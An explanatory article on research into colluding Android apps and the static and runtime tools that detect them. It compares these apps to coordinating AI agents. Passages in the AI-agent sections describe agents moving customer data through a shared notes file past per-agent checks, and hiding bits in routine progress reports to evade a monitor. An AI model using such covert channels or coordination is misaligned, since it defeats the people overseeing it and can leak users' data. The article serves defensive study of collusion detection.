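# Detecting Coordinating AI Agents: Lessons from Research on Colluding Mobile Apps

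## What is app collusion, and why compare it with coordinating AI agents?

App collusion is an attack in which two or more mobile apps carry out a harmful action together, each doing part of the work and communicating with another app in the group. Each app can look harmless when an analyst examines it separately. For example, one app may have permission to read the user's address book but no way to send it anywhere, while another has internet access but no sensitive data. They can steal the address book if the first app passes it to the second, which then sends it over the internet.

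Researchers have studied the problem mainly on Android since about 2011, when a proof of concept called Soundcomber showed how two apps could work together to steal banking details. Much of the later work comes from ACiD (Application Collusion Detection), a joint project of several British universities and Intel Security. Groups of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks using software tools, present a similar difficulty because a developer can test every agent in a group and still not know what the group can do.

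### How Android separates apps and lets them communicate

Android's main defence is to isolate apps from one another. According to *Application Sandbox*, a page of Android's official documentation, the system gives each app its own user ID and runs it in its own process. The kernel, the core of the operating system, keeps these processes apart, much as older Unix computers kept users' files separate. This isolated environment is called the app's sandbox. By default, a sandboxed app cannot read another app's data or dial the phone.

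An app that needs something outside its sandbox must request a permission, a right to use a protected resource such as contacts, location or the internet. According to Android's guide to permissions, the system grants install-time permissions automatically when the user installs the app, but prompts the user to allow or deny runtime permissions. (Before Android 6.0, users had to accept or refuse an app's whole list at installation.) Reading contacts requires a runtime permission because contacts are private user data, but internet access requires only an install-time permission. *Detecting malicious collusion between mobile software applications* (Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues, 2017) lists internet access among the "normal" permissions, which supposedly cannot cause real harm. A weather app therefore gets internet access without a prompt, which is reasonable when the app is considered on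 its own.

Developers build Android apps from components. An activity is a single screen, and a service does work in the background. A broadcast receiver responds to announcements, such as a low-battery warning, and a content provider gives other apps access to structured data, such as the contacts list. Each app has a manifest, a file that declares its components and the permissions it needs. Other apps can reach a component if the developer marks it as "exported".

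Components use intents to request actions from one another. An explicit intent names the component that should act, while an implicit intent describes the action and lets the system find a component that can perform it. In an example from Android's *Application fundamentals*, a camera app opens the email app's composing screen so that the user can share a picture. This kind of message passing, within one app or between several, is called inter-component communication (ICC).

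Most of this traffic is useful, and Android does little to restrict it. Bhandari, Ben Jaballah and colleagues (2016), in *Android Inter-App Communication Threats and Detection Techniques*, note that ICC needs no special permission and that apps don't have to tell the user about it. A developer can require any app that contacts a component to hold a certain permission, but this check is optional, and a developer who wants two apps to collude has no reason to add it.

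Apps can also communicate by leaving data where another app will find it. Shared preferences are small files in which an app stores its settings as pairs of names and values. They were not meant for communication between apps, but a developer could formerly make such a file readable by every app on the phone and use it to pass data. Accounts of when Android closed this route differ. *Detection of App Collusion Potential Using Logic Programming* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2017) dates the change to Android 4.4. Android's own documentation points to later versions. The developer guide describes a security error from Android 7.0 onwards, and the sandbox page places the explicit ban in Android 9, for apps that target that version or a later one. The route matters here because the standard example of collusion depends on it, though an intent could carry the same data today.

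### The contacts app and the weather app

The example appeared first in Asăvoae, Blasco and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Automated Android App Collusion Detection*, and again in the project's 2017 chapter. A contacts app has permission to read the address book. A weather app has permission to use the internet. The attack takes four steps:

1. The contacts app reads the address book.
2. It writes the entries to a shared preferences file.
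3. The weather app reads that file.
4. The weather app sends the entries to a server that the attacker controls.

Neither app breaks a rule. The contacts app may read contacts and write its own preferences, and the weather app may read a world-readable file and use the internet. Android's permissions control what each app can do, but none in this example controls where the address book may go after the contacts app has read it. Together, the two apps can therefore send the user's contacts to a stranger, although the user never gave any single app the right to do so.

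ACiD's definition generalises from this case. An action is an operation that Android's programming interface offers, such as recording audio, reading a file or sending data. A threat is a sequence of actions. In the example, the sequence is

T = ⟨read contacts, send through shared preferences, receive through shared preferences, send file⟩.

In the chapter by Asăvoae and colleagues, a set S of at least two apps realises a threat by collusion if

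- each app in S executes at least one action of the threat, and
- each app in S communicates with at least one other app.

The contacts app performs the first two actions in T and the weather app performs the last two, so both conditions hold. If the weather app had permission to read contacts and did everything itself, the theft would be just as harmful, but it would be ordinary malware. If the apps told each other only the time of day, there would be no shared threat.

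The definition's wording changed between the project's papers, which affects which apps count as colluding. In the 2016 version, Asăvoae and colleagues kept communication separate from the threat, which consisted only of reading the contacts and sending them out. Read strictly, that version excludes an app that only forwards data between colluding apps, because forwarding isn't part of the threat. The 2017 chapter explicitly includes such relays. Blasco and colleagues' paper on logic programming is stricter and requires the channels to join all the apps in the set into one connected graph. Without this requirement, four apps that communicate only in two separate pairs could count as a single colluding group.

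The project also defined "threat" broadly, to include theft of money and misuse of the phone's services as well as theft of information. For example, an app without permission to send text messages might instruct another app to send them to a premium-rate number. Bhandari and colleagues use a narrower definition that covers only leaks. Let p_a and p_b be the permissions of apps a and b. App a uses a permission that b lacks, α ∈ p_a − p_b, to obtain sensitive information ι. Some function of that information, f(ι), reaches b, possibly through other apps, and b then uses a permission β ∈ p_b to leak it. The function f is useful because it covers apps that encode or otherwise transform the data on the way. But the definition excludes the premium-rate fraud, because those apps pass an instruction rather than sensitive information.

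### Collusion, collaboration and the confused deputy

A user chooses a photograph in a picture app, the picture app places it in a file that an email app can also access, and the email app sends it. Asăvoae and colleagues use this as their example of collaboration, in which apps exchange information for a documented purpose that the user wants. As a series of operations, it is hard to distinguish from the theft of the contacts. In both cases, one app reads private data and puts it in a shared place, and a second app picks it up and sends it off the phone. The difference is that here the user asked for the transfer, can see it happen and benefits from it.

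Suppose instead that the picture app's developer has carelessly left all the user's pictures readable by every app, and a malicious app collects them and sends them out. The picture app is then a "confused deputy", a term the computer scientist Norm Hardy introduced in 1988 for a program that another program tricks into misusing its privileges. Nobody designed the picture app to help the malicious one.

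All three behaviours can satisfy ACiD's definition. The researchers accepted this because they wanted a purely technical test and judged that the circumstances that make software malicious, such as deceptive distribution, missing documentation and hidden functions, are practically impossible to formalise. *Wild Android collusions* (Blasco, Chen and colleagues, 2016) notes that collusion and confused deputy attacks leave the same traces on the user's device. They differ in whether the developer exposed the protected resource on purpose or by accident, and a developer who did it on purpose can always claim it was an accident.

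This seems the right choice for a first search, because a human analyst can still review a false alarm but won't see a missed attack. An alarm from a tool that follows the definition means only that a set of apps has the means to carry out a threat, which Blasco and colleagues call "collusion potential". Someone must then examine the apps' documentation, how they were distributed and their visible purpose to decide which behaviour the tool has found. This could take considerable work, because harmless apps use the same mechanisms all the time.

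### What checks on single apps miss

Most malware analysis examines one app at a time. Asăvoae and colleagues describe three services that Google ran when they wrote: one scanned its app store, another scanned apps on the phone, and the third looked for attacks over the network. None of them searched for collusion, and neither did commercial antivirus products.

In a small experiment, Dominik Maier and two colleagues divided AndroRAT, a well-known open-source program that lets an attacker control a phone remotely, between two apps. They put the main service, which runs in the background, into one app and the activity, the part with a screen, into the other. Bhandari and colleagues report that on VirusTotal, a website that runs a file through many antivirus engines, 15 of 56 engines flagged the original program and none flagged the divided version.

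The result shows that splitting a known piece of malware between two apps can be enough to evade every engine that had detected it, but it is weaker evidence of why. Antivirus engines often recognise malware by matching fragments of known code, and rearranging the code might defeat such matching even if it all stayed in one app. Bhandari and colleagues report no comparison with a copy that was rearranged but left whole, and they give a single figure for the divided version without specifying how the two halves were scanned. In addition, 41 of the 56 engines had missed the original. Still, even a good engine has little evidence to work with if it scans only one half, because each half lacks part of the program.

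### AI agents as parts of a larger system

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps by calling tools. A tool is a function that the surrounding software runs at the model's request, such as a web search, a database query or a command that sends an email. The software returns the result, usually as text, and the model uses it to choose the next step. An agent's tools limit what it can do directly, much as permissions limit an app.

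Developers can give different tools to agents working on the same task. Agents can influence one another through messages, when one agent's text becomes part of another's input. They can also use shared state, which is anything that several agents can read and write, such as a file, memory store, cache, or web page. An agent using shared state doesn't have to specify a recipient. For example, it may leave a note in a project folder on Monday, and a different agent that opens the folder on Thursday may act on it.

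Suppose a company gives one agent access to its customer database but not to the internet, and gives another agent the ability to publish web pages but no access to the database. Both can edit the same notes file. A tester who examines each agent separately will correctly find that the first cannot send anything out and the second cannot query customer records. But customer records can still reach the web if the first agent copies them into the notes file and the second publishes it. Checking each agent alone does not establish that the combination is safe, because the harm depends on a path through both agents and each check covers only part of that path. The comparison with colluding apps is based entirely on this point, and it doesn't require either agent to intend harm. The publishing agent may simply have the task of putting the notes online.

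In 2016, Blasco and other ACiD researchers described collusion as part of a general problem of software isolation, which arises wherever programs run in sandboxes, including virtual machines in server farms. They did not discuss language models. Even if coordinating agents pose the same kind of problem, the researchers' tools might not work on them. Whether they do depends heavily on how the agents communicate.

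### Visible and hidden communication

An overt channel is a mechanism intended for communication, such as a message or a shared file. A covert channel uses a resource that has some other purpose. Asăvoae and colleagues give the example of a phone's volume setting, which every app can read. One app changes the volume according to a prearranged code, and another watches the level and decodes it. Apps can also signal through processor load or the amount of free storage space. Computer scientists were already discussing covert channels in the 1970s, on large computers that many users shared.

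Bhandari and colleagues further divide covert channels into storage channels and timing channels. In a storage channel, the sender changes something that keeps its value until the receiver reads it. A timing channel uses a resource that stores nothing, so the receiver has to observe it at the right moment. The distinction between overt and covert channels is not always clear. Shared preferences were not meant for communication between apps, but the survey classifies them as an overt channel because Android provides them openly and an analyst knows where to look.

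Colluding apps on Android have little need for covert channels because the system provides so many overt ones, which makes collusion easier to detect. Dependency-based detection finds collusion by tracing which components, data and channels depend on one another. For the contacts and weather apps, it would show that the contents of the preferences file depend on the address book, that the weather app reads this file, and that what the app sends to the internet depends on what it read. Together, these links form a path from private data to the internet. The method doesn't require a theory of what the developer wanted, but every link must be visible, so an unnoticed covert channel leaves a gap in the path.

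Steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content, poses a different problem. Unlike encryption, which makes a message unreadable, it conceals that the message exists. For example, an agent might send another agent a routine progress report in which the word "large" stands for one and "big" stands for zero. The channel is overt, so a detector could correctly record that the report went from one agent to the other. But it would record the same link for every honest report between them, so the link wouldn't show which reports carried hidden messages.

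## How does static analysis find apps that could collude?

Static analysis examines a program without running it. For an Android app, a tool reads the manifest, which lists the app's permissions, and the compiled code, which shows what operations the app can perform. The analysis can cover code that runs only in rare circumstances, such as a theft triggered by a command from the attacker's server. Collusion is harder to detect this way because an analyst has to consider groups of apps, and the number of possible groups grows far faster than the number of apps.

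### Why a cheap filter comes first

A set of n apps contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a phone with 30 apps has 435 pairs to check. It also has 4,060 groups of three. With 100 apps, there are 4,950 pairs and more than 75 million groups of five. Blasco and colleagues worked with 50,174 apps, which form about 1.26 billion pairs.

One direct approach is to merge two apps into a single file and analyse that file with a tool designed for single apps. The program ApkCombiner does the merging, which Blasco and colleagues report takes three minutes per pair on average. At that rate, one computer would need about 7,000 years to merge every pair in their collection, not counting the time to analyse the merged apps. Each newly published app would add another 50,000 pairs.

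The ACiD researchers divided the work into two stages. A fast filter discards most combinations of apps, and a slower, more precise analysis examines the rest. The second stage can correct the filter's false alarms but not its missed attacks, so the filter should over-approximate, that is, treat each app as able to do everything its permissions and code might allow.

### Turning apps into facts and rules

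The researchers wrote their first filter in Prolog, a language that derives conclusions from facts and rules supplied by the programmer. A modified version of Androguard, an open-source tool for taking Android apps apart, first extracts three lists from each app: the protected resources it can access, the channels it can use to send data, and the channels it can use to receive data. Blasco and colleagues call these lists the app's access-send-receive signature. The access list comes from the app's permissions. For the other two, the tool searches the code for calls that send or receive data, then traces back through the code to find the text that identifies each channel, such as the name of a preferences file.

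The researchers then sorted permissions by what they let an app do. In Android 4.3, they counted 35 permissions that give access to sensitive information and 12 that let an app send information off the phone. Another 3 let an app spend the user's money, for example by sending text messages, and 39 let it control the phone's services.

For the contacts app and the weather app, the extracted facts would be:

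- access(contacts_app, READ_CONTACTS)
- send(contacts_app, prefs_file)
- access(weather_app, INTERNET)
- receive(weather_app, prefs_file)

Prolog can then apply the rules as follows:

1. An app with permission to read contacts can obtain sensitive information, so sensitive_info(contacts_app) holds.
2. An app with permission to use the internet can send information off the phone, so information_outside(weather_app) holds.
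3. If app A can send through a channel and app B can receive through the same channel, A can communicate with B. This gives communicate(contacts_app, weather_app, prefs_file).
4. If sensitive_info(A), information_outside(B) and communicate(A, B, channel) all hold, then A and B have the potential to collude in stealing information.

All three conditions of the last rule hold, so the filter flags the pair. It doesn't flag the pair in the opposite direction, because there is no channel from the weather app back to the contacts app. Knowing the direction helps an analyst who later has to reconstruct the attack. Similar rules cover theft of money and misuse of services. The filter can also apply the communication rule repeatedly to find a chain in which app A reaches app C through app B.

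The four facts don't include what the contacts app writes to the file. If it wrote only the user's preferred colour scheme, the facts would be the same and the rules would still raise the alarm. The rules also ignored the order of events, at least in the version that Asăvoae and colleagues described in 2016. An app that wrote to the file before reading the contacts would look the same as one that read the contacts first, as a theft requires.

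### The test on fourteen apps

When the researchers built the filter, they knew of no colluding apps in real use, so they wrote their own. Asăvoae and colleagues tested the rules on fourteen apps, eleven of which belonged to four colluding sets:

- Two apps stole documents, using shared preferences to pass them on.
- Four apps formed a botnet, a group of programs under an attacker's remote control. One received commands from the attacker's server and passed them to the others, which could send text messages, steal contacts, or start and stop tasks.
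- Three apps stole the address book. The first read it, the second forwarded it and the third sent it over the internet.
- Two apps stole the user's location.

The other three were a document viewer, an app for sharing text and a location viewer, all harmless. The filter found all four colluding sets, including the chain of three apps, but it also raised eight false alarms. One false alarm involved the document-stealing app and the harmless document viewer.

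Asăvoae and colleagues give two main reasons for the errors. First, some of the apps communicated through very common intents, such as a general request to view or send something, and the rules treated these as possible routes for collusion. An attacker would have little reason to use such intents, since any other app can register to receive them. Second, the rules checked whether two apps could share access to a sensitive resource, but not how they shared it.

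As Asăvoae and colleagues acknowledge, the test apps used only channels that the filter could recognise, so the perfect detection rate does not show how the filter would perform on other channels. The false alarms are more informative, because they occurred in a small set with only three harmless apps. Blasco and colleagues later reported that a similar test without the location apps also produced eight false alarms.

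### Making the rules work on a large collection

Common channels became a much bigger problem in the collection of 50,174 apps. Up to 40% of the apps could read from and write to external storage, the space that apps on a phone share for files. The tool couldn't tell which files an app used there, so its rules would have linked all of these apps to one another, producing around 200 million pairs. Blasco and colleagues therefore ignored external storage.

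They also removed three groups of intent actions, the labels that describe what an intent requests:

- 253 that only the operating system can send;
- 693 that seemed to belong to popular apps such as Facebook or Dropbox, mostly because at least five times as many apps sent them as received them;
- 208 for common tasks such as opening a document, because the phone would usually ask the user to choose an app, which would make an attack hard to hide.

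These exclusions are a reasonable way to reduce alarms, but they weaken the filter's main advantage. Among the crafted apps, the second address-book app passed the contacts to the third through external storage, so the rules could no longer link the two once storage was excluded. The researchers also published the list of excluded intents, so an attacker could choose a channel from it.

This trade-off made the filter fast. Blasco and colleagues needed about four seconds on an ordinary PC to extract the signature of an app with 9.5 megabytes of code, and had to do so only once per app. A query about an app with no potential partners then took 30 milliseconds on average, and no search for pairs took longer than 216 milliseconds. The researchers searched their malicious, unwanted and clean apps separately for sets that might leak account details, text messages or contacts. In each group, at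 least 70% of the apps showed no potential for this kind of collusion, so a slower tool could skip them.

### Scoring combinations of permissions

Rules written by experts can find only the kinds of collusion that the experts thought of. ACiD's second filter instead gives each set of apps a score based on statistics from a large sample of apps. For a set S, Asăvoae and colleagues define the likelihood of collusion as

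L(S) = L_threat(S) × L_com(S),

where L_threat is a score between 0 and 1 for how threatening the set's permissions are, and L_com is 1 if the apps can communicate and 0 if they cannot.

To calculate L_threat, the researchers first estimate λ_j, the probability that an app has permission j. Let x_j be 1 if the set has that permission and 0 if it does not. Treating permissions as independent of one another, the probability of the set's whole combination is

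P = ∏ λ_j^(x_j) × (1 − λ_j)^(1 − x_j).

Less likely combinations get higher scores. The score is ln(1/P) divided by the number of distinct permissions in the set, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

A rare permission isn't necessarily dangerous, however, and a dangerous one may be common. The researchers therefore adjust the estimates. If n_j of the N apps in the training sample have permission j, they set

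λ_j = (n_j + 1) / (N + 1 + β_j),

where β_j is 1 for an ordinary permission, N for a critical one and 2N for the most critical. Suppose that every app in a large sample has a certain permission. The estimate is then close to 1 if the permission is ordinary, 1/2 if it is critical and 1/3 if it is among the most critical. Having the permission adds ln(1/λ_j) to the total before the division, which is about 0, 0.69 and 1.10 respectively. A critical permission thus raises the total even if every app requests it.

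The program first calculates L_threat for each pair, which takes at most a second. It checks whether the apps can communicate only if the score exceeds a threshold. For intents, it uses DidFail, a research tool that traces possible data flows between apps, and for external storage it uses a simple rule based on permissions. The average time per pair, including this check, was 80 seconds. Even at one second per pair, checking Blasco and colleagues' collection would take about 40 years, so the Prolog filter, which describes each app once and then compares the descriptions, is better suited to a whole app store.

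The researchers validated the score on 240 pairs of apps, half of them colluding. With the threshold at 0.55, the results were:

| | Colluding pairs | Non-colluding pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 114 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 113 |

The filter caught 95% of the colluding pairs and wrongly flagged about 6% of the others. This false-positive rate matters much more in an app store, where very few pairs collude. Asăvoae and colleagues also warned that the good results might reflect a sample biased towards their method, and left this question for later work.

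Their own test on the fourteen crafted apps gives some reason for doubt. With a slightly lower threshold of 0.50, the filter found only two of the four colluding sets and raised five false alarms. It missed the document thieves because DidFail does not detect communication through shared preferences. For the same reason, L_com would be 0 for the contacts app and the weather app, so the filter would miss them whatever their permissions. The filter also failed to link the first and last address-book apps, which communicated only through the one in between, because it examined only pairs.

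The location thieves exposed a different weakness. Their threat score was 0.47, just below the threshold, while the botnet's contact-stealing app and the harmless location viewer together scored 1, the highest possible. The formula measures how rare or critical the permissions in a set are, but doesn't test whether one app's permissions supply what the other lacks. So two apps that need only a couple of ordinary-looking permissions to commit a theft can score lower than two unrelated apps that request many.

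Knowing that apps can communicate does little to reduce false alarms. Asăvoae and colleagues cite a finding by Elish, Yao and Ryder that 84.4% of non-colluding apps in the marketplace can communicate with other apps through intents. To reduce false alarms substantially, a tool has to determine what data the apps exchange.

### Following the data through the code

Taint analysis marks sensitive data at its source and follows the mark to see whether it reaches a sink. A static tool does this by reading the code. Suppose an app stores the phone's identification number in a variable, adds that variable to a longer text, puts the text into an intent and sends the intent. The tool marks the variable, then the text, then the intent. When the marked intent reaches the instruction that sends it, the tool reports a flow.

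FlowDroid, a widely used tool of this kind, analyzes one Android app at a time. Following the data precisely takes time for several reasons. Different parts of an app may call the same function, and the tool has to keep their data separate. It also has to track each field of an object separately, because one may contain a secret and another harmless data. Android apps also rely heavily on callbacks, pieces of code that the system runs when something happens, such as a change of location. One callback can register another, so a thorough tool must repeat its search until it finds no new callbacks.

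Bosu, Liu and colleagues, in *Collusive Data Leak and More* (2017), adapted FlowDroid to search for leaks between apps. Their tool, DIALDroid, divides each possible leak at the point where data passes from one app to another:

- An app has an *ICC exit leak* if sensitive data can flow from a source to a point where the app sends a message to another component.
- An app has an *ICC entry leak* if data can flow from a point where the app receives such a message to a sink, such as a network connection or a text message.

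If a message from the first kind of app can reach the second kind, the two apps form a complete path from private data to the outside world. Bosu and colleagues call this a collusive data leak. They separately record privilege escalation, in which an app receives data that it doesn't have permission to obtain itself. A leak can happen without privilege escalation if the receiving app already has permission to read the same data.

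DIALDroid works in four steps:

1. It reads the app's manifest and code to find where messages can enter and leave, and what address each outgoing message carries.
2. It runs taint analysis twice. The first run looks for flows from sensitive sources to outgoing messages, and the second for flows from incoming messages to sinks.
3. It stores the results in a database.
4. It searches the database for outgoing messages that match another app's entry points, and checks whether the sender's exit leak connects to an entry leak in the receiver.

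An explicit intent is easy to match because it names its recipient. For an implicit intent, DIALDroid uses the same kinds of test as Android, comparing the intent's action, category and data type with those the receiving app accepts. The leak query also compares the labels that the two apps use for each piece of data in a message. If the sender stores the phone's number under one label and the receiver reads a different one, no secret should pass between them. DIALDroid compares labels with a simple text search, so it can confuse a label with a longer one that contains it.

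The slow taint analysis therefore runs once per app, and only apps with exit leaks need to be matched with possible receivers. When Bosu and colleagues scanned 110,150 real apps, the analysis took 6,340 hours of computing time in total, but the matching took only 82 minutes.

To keep the analysis manageable, DIALDroid starts with precise settings, switches to less precise ones if a run takes longer than five minutes, and abandons an app after twenty. It also uses a modified version of an existing tool, IC3, to extract the messages apps send, called intents. On 1,000 real apps, IC3 found 30,640 intents, while the modified version found 39,080. If most of the additional intents are genuine, IC3 had missed more than a fifth of the messages, and any collusion that depended on them would have gone unnoticed.

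### How DIALDroid compares with other tools

Other researchers had tried different ways to extend single-app analysis. IccTA traces sensitive data between components of one app, so Bosu and colleagues used ApkCombiner to merge pairs of apps before running IccTA on them. This repeats the computationally intensive analysis for every pair, whereas COVERT and DidFail analyse each app only once. COVERT then uses formal methods to search the combined results for unsafe interactions. DidFail combines FlowDroid with Epicc, a tool that works out where an app's messages can go, but Bosu and colleagues say DidFail matches messages poorly.

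Bosu and colleagues compared DIALDroid with COVERT and with the combination of IccTA and ApkCombiner, using 21 test cases from three sets of small example apps. A case could contain more than one leak. They did not include DidFail in the comparison.

| Tool | Leaks found | Leaks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIALDroid | 22 | 2 | 0 |
| COVERT | 11 | 12 | 323 |
| IccTA with ApkCombiner | 3 | 20 | 0 |

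The paper gives DIALDroid's recall, the share of real leaks it found, as 91.2%, but 22 out of 24 is 91.7%. The counts for the other two tools add up to 23 leaks, while their published recall figures fit a total of 24. These discrepancies are too small to change the tools' ranking.

COVERT raised 323 false alarms by pairing apps that did not exchange the data in question. Bosu and colleagues attribute these errors to inaccurate matching of intents. The Prolog filter had the same weakness, which shows that accurate detection depends heavily on knowing where a message can go. IccTA's lack of false alarms is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the researchers did not test it on the pairs that COVERT had wrongly reported. Its detection rate was low largely because ApkCombiner could not merge 62% of the pairs.

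DIALDroid's own score should be read with caution because its developers ran the comparison. They also identified the nine leaks between apps in one of the three test sets, whose creators had not described any, and DIALDroid found all nine. It did much worse on the related task of detecting privilege escalation, finding five of nine cases and missing those in which data passed through an intermediate component.

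DIALDroid's advantage in speed is harder to dispute. The researchers ran all three tools on 57 randomly chosen apps from Google Play, which form 1,596 pairs. ApkCombiner merged only 501 of the pairs, and IccTA took 203 hours to analyse those. COVERT crashed after 26 hours. DIALDroid finished in 6.1 hours, though it abandoned two apps that exceeded its time limit. According to Blasco and colleagues, ApkCombiner's 31% success rate here is far below the 88% its developers reported for their own collection of 3,000 apps.

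### Checking every possible run

Even a complete path in DIALDroid's database is only an approximation, because the tool joins separate analyses and sometimes uses crude settings. Model checking offers stronger evidence. It builds a mathematical model of a program and explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a state that breaks a given rule, it can show the steps that led there, and if it explores every state without finding one, the model satisfies the rule.

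Asăvoae and colleagues used the K framework, in which researchers define a programming language precisely enough for a computer to run and analyse programs written in it. They defined rules for the roughly 220 instructions in Android's compiled code and for some of the services Android provides to apps. A model checker then searches the combined behaviour of a set of apps for information theft.

The researchers made two versions. The concrete version models the apps in detail, including the objects in their memory. Each object has a label showing whether it contains sensitive data and which apps helped create it. The model checker reports collusion if an app sends out a sensitive object that a different app helped create.

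The abstract version leaves out most of this detail and records only which pieces of data depend on others. It makes several simplifications:

- When the program reaches a choice, such as an "if" statement, the model checker explores both branches, regardless of the condition.
- It goes through each loop at most once.
- If an app passes a secret to one of Android's functions, anything else involved in that call counts as containing the secret too.
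- If an object contains both a secret and harmless data, anything the app reads from it counts as secret.

Every rule except the one for loops can create false alarms. For example, if an app reads only the time from an object that also contains the user's location, the analysis would treat the app as having read the location. The advantage of such broad assumptions is that if the analysis finds no way for a secret to get from one app to the outside world through another, there should be no way in the real program either.

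This guarantee depends on the abstract version including every relevant behaviour of the concrete one. Asăvoae and colleagues describe their method as sound for showing that apps are clean, but they left the formal proof of this link between the two versions to future work. Their 2016 paper had stated the goal in the other direction, as proving that any collusion in the simplified code also exists in the original. That can't be proved for the later abstraction, which allows false alarms by design. The later abstraction also covers only communication through intents, so a "clean" result doesn't rule out collusion through other channels.

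In an early example, Asăvoae and colleagues used a model checker to compare two pairs of apps. In each pair, the first app broadcast the user's location and the second received it. One receiver published the location on the internet, while the other published something else. The model checker correctly told the pairs apart and produced a trace of the theft, from reading the location to publishing it. The Prolog filter could not easily tell the pairs apart, because they differ in what the second app does with the data.

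### Why model checking is hard to scale

A program's number of possible states can grow exponentially with its size, a problem known as state-space explosion. Analyzing apps together makes this worse because their state counts can multiply. Two apps with 1,000 possible states each can have up to a million combined states, and a third app of the same size could raise the total to a billion.

Asăvoae and colleagues measured how long each version took on eight pairs of small apps, each app containing about 100 lines of Java. Two pairs colluded to steal the user's location, and the other six were variants in which the researchers had broken the attack, for example by changing the name of the message that the receiver waited for. Half the pairs contained a loop whose number of repetitions depended on something outside the program. The concrete version took about a minute for each pair without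 a loop and ran out of time on all four with one, so it confirmed only one of the two thefts. The abstract version classified all eight pairs correctly, in 30 to 34 seconds each.

The abstraction solved the problem with loops, but half a minute is a long time for such tiny programs. The researchers still expected the method to scale because of its abstractions, though they had not yet tried it on real apps and did not know where the bottlenecks would be.

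In *Detecting Colluding Inter-App Communication in Mobile Environment*, Casolare, Martinelli and colleagues (2020) modelled each of an app's methods separately, then used a model checker to pick out those that write to a shared resource and those that read from one. For each method that writes, their program generates logical formulas from the text strings in the method's code, one of which may be the resource's name. If the same formula is true of a reading method in another app, the program reports collusion. It can therefore link two apps that use the same preferences file without exploring everything the apps could do together.

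The method correctly classified all 1,092 apps it was tested on. However, researchers had written or automatically generated all 522 colluding apps, 20 of them for this study. Both apps in a colluding pair also contained the name of the shared resource as fixed text, which an attacker could easily avoid. The published formulas describe how apps write and read data, but not whether the data is sensitive. The test therefore shows that the method can recognise apps built to share a named resource, but not how it would classify the many real apps that share one for harmless reasons.

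### Code and messages that static tools cannot follow

Some of the gaps arise because an app can use reflection, which looks up a function by name while the app is running, instead of naming the function directly in the code. Bosu and colleagues state that DIALDroid can follow such a call only if the name appears as fixed text. If an attacker assembles the name from fragments or gets it from a server, the tool loses track of the data.

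The material a tool reads may also not include all of an app's code. Android apps can include native code, which runs directly on the phone's processor, alongside the bytecode that the tools above analyse. If an app passes the address book to a native function, a tool that reads only bytecode has to rely on assumptions about what the function returns. Code that an app downloads and loads at run time is even harder to analyse because it isn't in the package the analyst examines. The first version of an app might contain only a harmless game and a mechanism for loading more code.

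Message addresses raise a similar difficulty. If an app works out an intent's action while it runs, a static tool may be able to determine only that the action could be any text. Treating the message as if it could reach every app would avoid missing real connections but create a huge number of false ones. Bosu and colleagues cite earlier research in which 95% of the links from such unresolved messages were impossible. DIALDroid therefore ignores these messages, which helps explain why it raises few false alarms but also gives attackers a simple way to avoid detection.

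Finally, each tool covers only certain channels. The example of the contacts app and the weather app, which communicate through a preferences file, shows how much this matters:

| Method | Channels covered | Would it find the theft through the preferences file? |
|---|---|---|
| Prolog filter | Implicit intents, shared preferences and, in small sets, external storage | Yes, if it can trace the file's name |
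| Probabilistic filter | Intents and external storage | No |
| DIALDroid | Messages between components, mainly intents | No |
| Model checking in K (abstract version) | Intents | No |
| Casolare and colleagues' method | Shared preferences, external storage, broadcasts and remote procedure calls (requests to run a function in another app) | Yes, if both apps contain the file's name as fixed text |

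DIALDroid and the K model checker analyse data flow more closely than the Prolog filter, but they would miss the standard example of collusion as originally described. They could find the theft of the address book if the contacts app sent it in an intent.

Developers could extend these tools to cover more overt channels, but covert ones are harder to list. Blasco and colleagues compiled the programming terms that indicate several covert channels. For example, an app that signals through the phone's volume must call the functions that change it, but a music player calls them too. Their list has no term for signals sent through processor load. Any calculation affects the load, so there is no particular instruction for a static tool to look for.

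## How do monitors on a running phone detect collusion, and which channels do they miss?

*Soundcomber* (Schlegel, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) presented two Android apps that could steal a credit card number without sending each other a message. The first app, also called Soundcomber, had permission to use the microphone but not the internet. It could pass for a voice dialler or a voice memo app, which both need the microphone. The second, Deliverer, had internet access but could not record sound. Neither app held both permissions, a combination that a cautious user or a security tool would refuse.

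Soundcomber recorded the start of each outgoing call and used speech recognition to check whether the greeting belonged to a bank's automated phone menu. If it did, the app followed a stored outline of that menu to the point where the bank asks for a card number, and extracted the digits the caller spoke or typed. Doing this on the phone greatly reduced the data it had to pass on, since a minute of recorded sound takes up about 94 kilobytes and a 16-digit card number fits into 54 bits.

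The researchers tried four ways of passing those bits to Deliverer:

- **Vibration setting.** Android announces every change of this setting to any app that has registered for the announcement. The apps exchanged 87 bits per second this way.
- **Volume setting.** The volume has eight levels, so each change can carry three bits. With one change every 20 milliseconds, the rate was 150 bits per second.
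- **Screen.** An app can ask Android to keep the screen on. On the phone they used, a very short request triggered an announcement to other apps before the screen had time to light up. This channel carried about 5 bits per second.
- **File locks.** One app locks a file or leaves it unlocked, and the other tests which it is. This was the fastest channel, at 685 bits per second.

Even the screen channel could deliver a card number in about 11 seconds. Capturing the number was less reliable. Soundcomber recognised only 55% of calls to the banks' phone lines, though in 20 tests it never mistook an ordinary conversation for such a call. It recovered 85% of typed card numbers and 55% of spoken ones without error. Neither of the two antivirus apps the researchers tried reported Soundcomber.

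Schlegel and colleagues also built a defence that replaces the recording with silence whenever the user calls a number on a protected list. This protects the audio of those calls, but apps that steal other data can still use the four channels. A more general defence has to detect what passes between apps or which apps are in contact.

Unlike static analysis, a monitor built into the phone's operating system can read a message's address when an app sends the message, even if the app worked out that address only a moment earlier. It also has to check only the apps on one phone and the links they actually form, instead of a billion possible pairs in an app store. But it can't report a theft before the apps attempt it, and every check makes the user wait.

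### Following marked data through a running phone

TaintDroid is a modified version of Android that performs taint analysis while apps run. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues first published it in 2010 and described the full version in *TaintDroid* (2014). The system gives each variable in an app a tag that records which kinds of sensitive information the variable contains, such as location or contacts. Each tag has 32 bits, so TaintDroid can distinguish up to 32 kinds.

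Let τ(x) be the tag of variable x. As an app runs, TaintDroid updates the tags by rules such as these:

- If the app copies b into a, then τ(a) becomes τ(b).
- If the app combines b and c to calculate a, then τ(a) becomes τ(b) ∪ τ(c), so a carries the marks of both.
- If the app sets a to a constant, such as the number 5, then τ(a) becomes empty.

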